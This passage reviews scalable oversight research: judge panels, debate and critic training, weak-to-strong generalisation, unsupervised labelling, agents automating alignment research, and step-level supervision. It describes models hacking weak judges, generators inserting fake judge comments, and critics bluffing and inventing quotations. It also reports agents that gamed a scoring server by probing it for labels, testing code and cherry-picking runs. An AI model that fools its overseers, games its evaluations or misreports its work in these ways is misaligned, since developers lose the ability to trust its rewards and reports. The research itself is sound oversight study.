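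Letting the judges talk to each other did not help either. When Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own, accuracy fell in every configuration. Carro and colleagues found a possible reason in panels of copies of one model. Judges that started in the minority with a correct belief often gave it up, even when they had been more confident than minority judges with a false belief, which switched to the correct answer less often. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

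## Training a strong model against a weak judge

A judge that is usually right about a model's current answers may be wrong about most of the answers the model gives after training. Training makes a model repeat whatever earned a reward, so if the judge wrongly rewards a rare kind of answer, that kind can become common.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the ordinary wrong ones. One answer in a thousand is wrong but uses a trick, and the judge approves 95 per cent of those. A researcher who tests the judge will find it right about 75 per cent of the time and may never come across the trick. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the total to 100 per cent. After ten rounds, 99 per cent of the answers are right, because ordinary mistakes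 have almost disappeared. But the ratio of trick answers to right answers grows by a factor of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, in every round. Trick answers make up about half of the total after 36 rounds and 98 per cent after 60. Over those 60 rounds the judge's approval rate rises from 55 to 95 per cent, so the developers can't detect the problem from the reward.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar outcome, but without the early gain. Models were trained on school mathematics problems with a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. Training made the wrong answers more convincing. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the original judge accepted 44 per cent of them before training and 93 per cent afterwards. When the reward came from the answer key instead,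 accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge became no easier to fool.

### Training debaters to win

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* showed that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model, and they argued about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers continued the debate from each version and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The training did not use the correct answers.

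Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters' speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words after training, whereas the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. The consultants also seem to have learned what appealed to one particular judge. Across versions of each model, the correlation between win rates with the training judge and with a different judge, GPT-4o, was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants.

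Refutation contributed little to the result. Over all of training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debate and 75 per cent after double consultancy, in which neither adviser sees the other's case. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates.

The researchers also told each debater which answer to defend, so their experiment could show whether the judge became more accurate, but not whether the model's own answers improved, which is what developers want from training.

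### Adding a critic to the training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, tests whether the answers improve. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in American mathematics competitions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The model started slightly below the judge's level but soon passed it.

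One copy of the model, the generator, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share, so six favourable votes give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The generator and critic can both reason privately before they write, and each role gets about half of every training batch.

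In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team says it does not mind if the critic sometimes lies, because after training, developers would use only the generator's first response.

The researchers compared this method with two others. In the baseline, the judge rewards the generator without input from a critic. In the other, the generator's reward depends on whether its answer matches the true one, which gives an approximate upper limit on performance.

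To track the judge's performance, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

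A judge that approves 60 of 70 right answers and rejects 20 of 30 wrong ones, as in the earlier macro-F1 example, has an MCC of 0.52 and an accuracy of 80 per cent. If the generator learns to fool the judge, so that the judge approves 69 right answers and 28 wrong ones, the judge's accuracy falls to 71 per cent and its MCC to 0.14. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything.

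### A small gain that lasts

Without a critic, the model's accuracy on the validation set peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Training on true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6).

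That figure is a rough estimate, because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were one point lower, the share recovered would be 57 per cent, and if it were one point higher, 37 per cent. The researchers put the probability that debate really has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

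Comparing the peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. To stop training at the peak, developers need to know the model's accuracy, and the researchers knew it only because they had the answers. Where nobody has the answers, developers see a reward that keeps rising after the model starts getting worse. With a critic, they could stop much later and still have a model close to its best, which matters more than a gain of 2 points at the peak.

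Some of this stability may come from slower training, since a slower run might take longer to go wrong. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter, and used only half of the data to train the generator. To check whether the two players were still learning, they pitted versions of the generator and critic from slightly different stages of training against each other. Neither was clearly improving after about 40 per cent of the run, when accuracy also levelled off, so slower training seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Running the baseline at the same lower rate would test this more directly.

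The transcripts also suggest that the critic changed what the generator learned. Without a critic, the generator began to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

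Judge hacking also carries over easily to new problems. With only a fifth of the training data, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on problems it had not seen, while the model that learned from the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward there. A likely reason is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

The critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned a reward only when the judge voted against the generator.

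Training the critic along with the generator seems to have been necessary, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. This need not conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that stronger critiques added little, because Arcadia was selecting answers, not training a model. During training, a generator can learn a trick that works against the critic on every question, and a fixed critic never learns to expose it.

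### Weaker judges and the limits on the critic

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator hacked this judge quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

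The players' arguments were less encouraging. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations or accusing the generator of misreading the problem. In its rebuttals, the generator used capital letters and made accusations of its own. The judge nevertheless focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, apparently because the generator could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a false answer. The researchers consider this a mild test because the model had not learned through training to mislead people.

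Knowing that an answer is wrong did not make it easy to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, but improved slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge tended not to change its verdict. Elasky and colleagues likewise suspected that a good critic is not enough by itself.

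In all the main debate runs, the researchers kept critiques between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The post reports that the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers conclude that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

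Some errors take more than the critic's 150-word limit to explain. If the critic cannot explain a subtle mistake to the judge, the generator keeps its reward and learns to repeat the mistake. Raising the limit lets the critic explain more but also gives it more room to manipulate the judge. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the generator's accuracy remained stable.

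### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The generator became more accurate with a critic than without one, though less accurate than with true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. These results came from one run of each method.

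The model's answers can improve while the judge gets worse because the training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge approves 80 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 30 and 10 per cent. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but it still approves them more often than wrong ones, so training favours them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the generator would have nothing to learn from.

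*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* identifies the choice of problems as a key difference between the two experiments. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems, and the DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. However, without a word limit, the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge, so harder problems did not prevent judge hacking.

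Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which give the critic the last word and always reward it for a rejection, even when the solution is right. But DeepMind's main experiment had both of these rules too. A stronger judge may have helped DeepMind, but Wells and colleagues still saw the same behaviour develop, though more slowly, when the judge was as capable as the debaters. The strict word limit therefore looks like the most important difference, though confirming this would take an experiment that combined one team's rules with the other's models.

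### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Developers would like to know before training how soon a model will fool its judge, and how badly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, examined whether this depends on the quality of the judge or on the gap in ability between judge and model. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using eight different judges and no critic. He measured the damage by the fooled fraction

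h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts later. If the judge goes from accepting 16 per cent of wrong answers to accepting 47 per cent, h is 0.37.

The table gives results for the smaller model with five of the judges. The score before training is the probability that the judge rates a random right answer above a random wrong one.

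| Judge | Score before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Fooled fraction at the end | Steps until it reached 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 14 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 17 |
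| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 49 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, the models fooled better judges less (correlation −0.69). Judge size was a less reliable predictor, since the three largest judges ended with very different fooled fractions.

The results on speed do not support the idea that a larger lead in ability makes a judge harder to fool. The 0.5-billion-parameter model was further behind its 3-billion-parameter judge than the 1.5-billion-parameter model was behind its 7-billion-parameter judge, yet it reached a fooled fraction of one half about 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality.

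His experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the model, which are the main concern in scalable oversight. Only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. In the DeepMind study, a weakened judge failed faster, but weakening a judge both lowers its quality and changes the gap between judge and model, so either could explain the result.

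None of Wang's combinations clearly improved accuracy on new problems. With true answers as the reward, the larger model gained about 5 percentage points, so the judge was probably the reason it did not clearly improve otherwise. The smaller model made no clear gain even with true answers. The mistakes the judges missed often looked ordinary. In one fluent solution, every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

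### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. Their judges had the correct answer for comparison but sometimes approved replies that contained no solution, such as a bare assurance that the answer was right. A model can learn to give such a reply only if it already writes it occasionally and the judge approves it. They therefore calculated what they call exposure, the number of rewards that each kind of reply should earn per training step:

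exposure = N × p × F

Exposure is N × p × F, where N is the number of answers per step (256), p is the share of the model's answers that are of a given kind before training, and F is the share of those that the judge approves. A kind of answer that the model writes 1 per cent of the time and the judge approves 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that the model writes 4 per cent of the time and the judge approves 40 per cent of the time has an exposure of 4.1, so the model should exploit it first, even though the first kind would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

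The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest approval rate in only six. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs. Their predictions were right in all six runs where the model had only two flaws to choose from, and in three of the four where the researchers had blocked one of the flaws.

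Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and adjusts the model according to how much better than the group each answer did. If the judge approves a share q of the answers, each approved answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 1.9 if the judge approves 20 per cent of the answers and 0.7 if it approves 65 per cent. On a hard problem, a worthless reply may be the only one the judge approves, so it changes the model much more than it would on an easy one. This is bad for oversight because developers most need a reliable judge on hard problems.

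A judge's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well it resists exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version trained specifically to check answers. The trained version was more accurate on the model's own answers (97.9 per cent against 93.3), but on hard problems the model exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. Wang therefore limits his finding about better judges to general-purpose models not specially trained as judges.

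The method has not yet predicted judge hacking that arose on its own. Only 19 of the model's 174,760 natural answers contained any of the 14 kinds of worthless reply, and without added examples the model exploited none of them in 300 steps. The researchers had to add examples to its earlier training data to make these replies common enough. Developers could use exposure to rank flaws they already know about, but a more capable model might find others.

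### Why mathematics may flatter debate

All the training experiments since 2024 described here used mathematics, because researchers could check the final answers. A false step in a calculation is easier to expose than a weak reason for preferring one research plan to another. DeepMind's judge could also solve two-thirds of the problems by itself, so it often had its own answer to compare with the generator's. On a task it could not do at all, it would depend much more on the players' output.

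Having the answers also helped the researchers design the training. They could see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and check that the limits they chose prevented this. Developers who train a model to write research plans would see the reward but not the accuracy, so they would have to guess whether a rule that worked in mathematics also worked for research plans.

Testing debate on mathematics may make it look worse than it is, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposes a false step, the answer may still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Ruling only on the disputed step would be easier and closer to what debate theory recommends.

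The DeepMind team plans to study debate on fuzzy tasks. It suggests using smaller models as the debaters and the judge, with a more powerful model's assessment of the results as a stand-in for the truth. But the more powerful model could make the same mistakes as the judge. Wang cites evidence that a model trained against a judge that reasons before deciding can score well with a stronger judge partly by misleading it too.

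## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Amplification, debate and critics are all meant to improve the overseer's verdicts. An alternative is to accept that the verdicts contain mistakes and rely on the strong model to generalise correctly from them. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor.

This could work because a model trained on huge amounts of text and code may already be able to tell safe code from dangerous code. The labels then only have to indicate which of the things it can recognise the developers want it to report. Labels that are right 70 per cent of the time might be enough for that.

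### Three training runs

In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this idea with a small model in place of the human overseer. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Each experiment had three runs:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on the correct answers to half of a dataset. The supervisor then labelled the other half.
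2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find its ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covered. In almost every pairing the student did better than its supervisor, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

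| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tests, such as judging whether an answer or an excuse is valid | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
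| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences |

Of the three tasks, predicting preferences gave the weakest results. It is also the closest to real oversight, because it is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The tasks also showed no common trend to extrapolate. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tests and less of it in chess.

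In training through intermediate models, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. This resembles the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues analysed. The method helped considerably in chess, where training worked much better when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student, but it helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on preferences.

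### Letting the student disagree

The most successful change on the language tests was an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training pushes the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, training pushes it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α)w + αs

Here w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, s is the student's answer rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and α is the weight on the student's answer. Suppose w is 0.3 and the student gives yes a high probability, so s is 1. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the student can keep answering yes. Without the confidence loss, the target would be 0.3 and training would push the student towards no.

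Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero during the first fifth of training, so the student learned mostly from the supervisor's labels at first. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. When the supervisor and student were close in ability, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, which makes sense because a student that knows little more than its supervisor gains little from training on its own predictions.

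The method also needs a safeguard against the student becoming confident in the same answer to every question. To prevent this, the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes, which suited datasets with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They say this balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it would not apply directly to tasks like writing a research plan.

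### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student that trains for too long starts to learn its supervisor's errors. On the language tests, stopping ordinary training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than continuing to the end. But finding that moment requires the correct answers. Developers face the same difficulty when a model starts to fool its judge.

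The student copies its supervisor's errors more when they are easy to predict. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. The student became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random and so unpredictable, but did little better than its supervisor when it could easily predict them. In an extreme version, they added the supervisor's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from around 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with the confidence loss.

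The researchers regard the ease of imitating the supervisor as a major difference between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. In the experiments, large models were surprisingly bad at imitating small ones, and the largest students copied the fewest errors. But models that learn from human writing are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. It could therefore be easier for a future model to learn what its overseer would say than what is true, and both would fit the training labels.

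The researchers also used image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures, to check whether the gains depended on human answers in the models' original training data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent. One student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, recovering about 42 per cent of the gap. So a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen labelled examples of the task before. But people are good at recognising objects, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that no person has.

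Mathematical work has since identified some conditions under which students beat their supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image network supervising a slightly more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but longer training can undo this improvement, much as happened in the language tests. With little data, the student may fit the wrong labels without harm or fail to generalise, depending on the amount of data.

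*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies a case in which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, the paper found a smaller improvement or none. The networks are far simpler than language models, and the result assumes a particular kind of target, so it is evidence that large gains are possible, but weaker evidence that developers should expect them.

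The student may not need to be the stronger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies students with the same capacity and training rule as their teachers. In its analysis, both the number of examples the teacher labels and the size of the student matter. If that holds more widely, some of the gain in experiments like those of Burns and colleagues could come from the training procedure rather than from the student's superior knowledge.

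### From easy examples to hard ones

People tend to label easy examples most reliably, so developers could train a model only on those and hope that it also learns to handle hard ones (easy-to-hard generalisation). The labels would be correct, but the training data would not represent the hard examples.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often human players solve them. They trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, those rated below a cut-off that they varied between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before training and sometimes slightly worse.

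On the language tests, large models trained on easy examples often did well. Including harder examples still tended to raise accuracy, even though the researchers kept the total number the same and all the labels were correct. The easy examples evidently left out something the models needed for the hard ones. An overseer who can label only the easy cases has no direct way to find out what is missing.

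### Labels from the model itself

If the strong model already knows the answers, developers might not need the weak labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data with a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for the set of labels that gets the highest score on

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled correct. α sets the balance between P and I. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could make every label predictable by labelling everything "true".

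The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Early mistakes usually do little harm because the search can return to an example and relabel it.

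Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones. They were right about solutions to school mathematics problems 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for models trained on correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, models trained on these labels scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for models trained on ordinary human labels.

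One task is closer to the situation scalable oversight addresses, because the model was much better at it than people. The model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached about 80 per cent, as did training on the correct labels. Researchers could check these answers because the bloggers had stated their gender, but few questions about the safety of an AI system have recorded answers to check against.

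The researchers also trained a reward model on ICM labels, then used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they may not reflect faults that this model fails to detect.

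ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the instructions pointed to the sun, but even clear instructions may not be enough. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on a dataset of political statements and asked for labels of factual accuracy. The labels from all but one method matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The methods that failed included some that train on easy examples and some that use no labels.

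*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods can work because labels that the original model finds likely as a set are simple relative to what it has already learned, and preferring simple explanations guards against overfitting. This argument relies on the model closely approximating the process that produced the data. If the model has absorbed a popular misconception, labels based on it may look just as coherent as true ones. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model has understood what they want, and suggest doing so with critics and other forms of scalable oversight.

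### Giving the problem to AI agents

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that AI agents made much more progress on weak-to-strong training than two of the company's researchers. The researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000.

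The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The agents could invent methods, train models and share their findings, and each started with a different suggested research direction. The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned the share of the gap recovered.

The comparison with the human researchers is not quite fair, because the humans tuned known methods while the agents could devise new ones. The agents could also request as many test scores as they liked and use them to choose methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that this in effect made the test set part of the development process.

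Results on other datasets better show how useful the methods are. The agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The second method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much worse for code.

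The agents also tried to game the task in several ways that the researchers had not predicted:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the supervisor.
- In coding, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked.
- Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.
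- Some retrained a model with many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions did not prevent the cheating unless the limit was extremely strict.

The improvement did not carry over to a production model. When the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 78 per cent of the gap, not 97. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and uses those estimates to correct the labels. Sonnet's preferences on the production data were too faint to help correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited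 those preferences poorly by asking only for a choice between A and B, and they tested only one method. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a gain at that scale, but there is no evidence of one yet.

### When there is no ceiling to measure

The agents could make progress because a server with the correct answers scored their results. Nobody can run such a server for the tasks where people most need oversight, so a developer cannot calculate how much of the gap the student has recovered. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes this objection about fuzzy tasks in safety research. Since nobody can evaluate performance on those tasks directly, developers would have to predict how a model trained on easier tasks will behave on them.

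How often a student model agrees with its overseer is a poor measure of the student's accuracy. Suppose an overseer answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A student that answers every question correctly agrees with the overseer on those 80. A second student gets 70 of those 80 right, along with 10 of the 20 that the overseer got wrong. It is no more accurate than the overseer, but it also agrees with the overseer on 80 questions: the 70 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. A student that copies all of the overseer's answers has the highest agreement, 100 out of 100, but it too gets only 80 right.

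The successes so far may also come from an unusually favourable period. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike, who worked on both the OpenAI and the Anthropic experiments, as saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman.

The main reply is that researchers can study generalisation on tasks where they do have the answers, and learn when it can be trusted. The blog-post experiment shows that models can outperform people on some of these tasks. Burns and colleagues also suggest signs of success that developers could check without knowing the correct answers, such as whether the student answers related questions consistently and whether its knowledge can be drawn out without large changes to the model. These signs can mislead, because a model that labels statements by their political leaning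 rather than their truth could also be consistent.

Results on one task currently predict results on another poorly, which limits how far this reply can be trusted. The same basic approach recovered half or more of the gap on many language tests but a tenth of it on human preferences. A method that the agents developed on chat data worked in mathematics but made results worse in coding.

Developers could combine better verdicts with better generalisation by using debate or a critic to improve the labels and then training a student on them. If the student's accuracy has a ceiling of 90 per cent, and the student recovers half of the gap between the overseer's accuracy and that ceiling, raising the overseer's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent would raise the student's from 75 to 80 per cent.

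The student might recover less with the better labels, though. If the help removes the overseer's careless mistakes but not their misconceptions, the remaining errors will be more systematic and easier for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues point out that their design can also compare scalable oversight methods. Researchers could train one student on verdicts people reached alone and another on verdicts they reached with help, and see which student is more accurate.

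## Checking the steps of reasoning instead of the answer

Supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments label whole answers, but most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought gives an overseer more to check. Developers can use it in three ways that people often confuse. They can reward the model for each correct step, which is called process supervision, train it to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow, or read the reasoning without training on it, looking for signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a test. These uses can conflict, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see.

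### Rewarding correct steps

A model can make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the right answer. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, then reinforces the faulty reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it doesn't show where the solution failed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested whether labelling individual steps would produce a better reward model. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. People labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

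The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps with a probability of 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

To test the reward model trained on reasoning steps, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems and kept the one the model ranked highest. These choices were right 78.2 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did worse, as did taking the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model's choices were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the model trained on final answers.

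The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison. They trained smaller models on identical sets, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels again did better. An earlier study of school mathematics had found little difference between the two methods, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of step labels.

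Current models are far better at mathematics, but two features of the experiment's design still limit what we can conclude from it about oversight. The labellers could see the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. Someone overseeing work beyond their ability wouldn't have that answer. The researchers also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better, a step-level form of judge hacking.

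Step labels also take a lot of labour to produce. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes rewarding a checker only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds. To predict this well, the checker has to examine the steps, so it also gets better at judging them. This saves labour but still requires known outcomes. *BioPRM* (2026) extends process supervision to biological laboratory protocols, and other projects have extended it to science and medicine. For AI agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. The step labels then depend on someone being able to judge that outcome.

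### Finding the wrong step

Reward models trained on reasoning steps have not generalised well. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that they typically failed on mathematics problems harder than those in the standard collections, and did worse than ordinary models prompted to act as critics.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give more recent figures. They used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had marked about 780 wrong steps. The average solution had about nine steps, four of them wrong. The main measure was

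balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S)

where R is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags and S is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. The strongest specialised reward models in the benchmark's original tests scored between 35 and 60.

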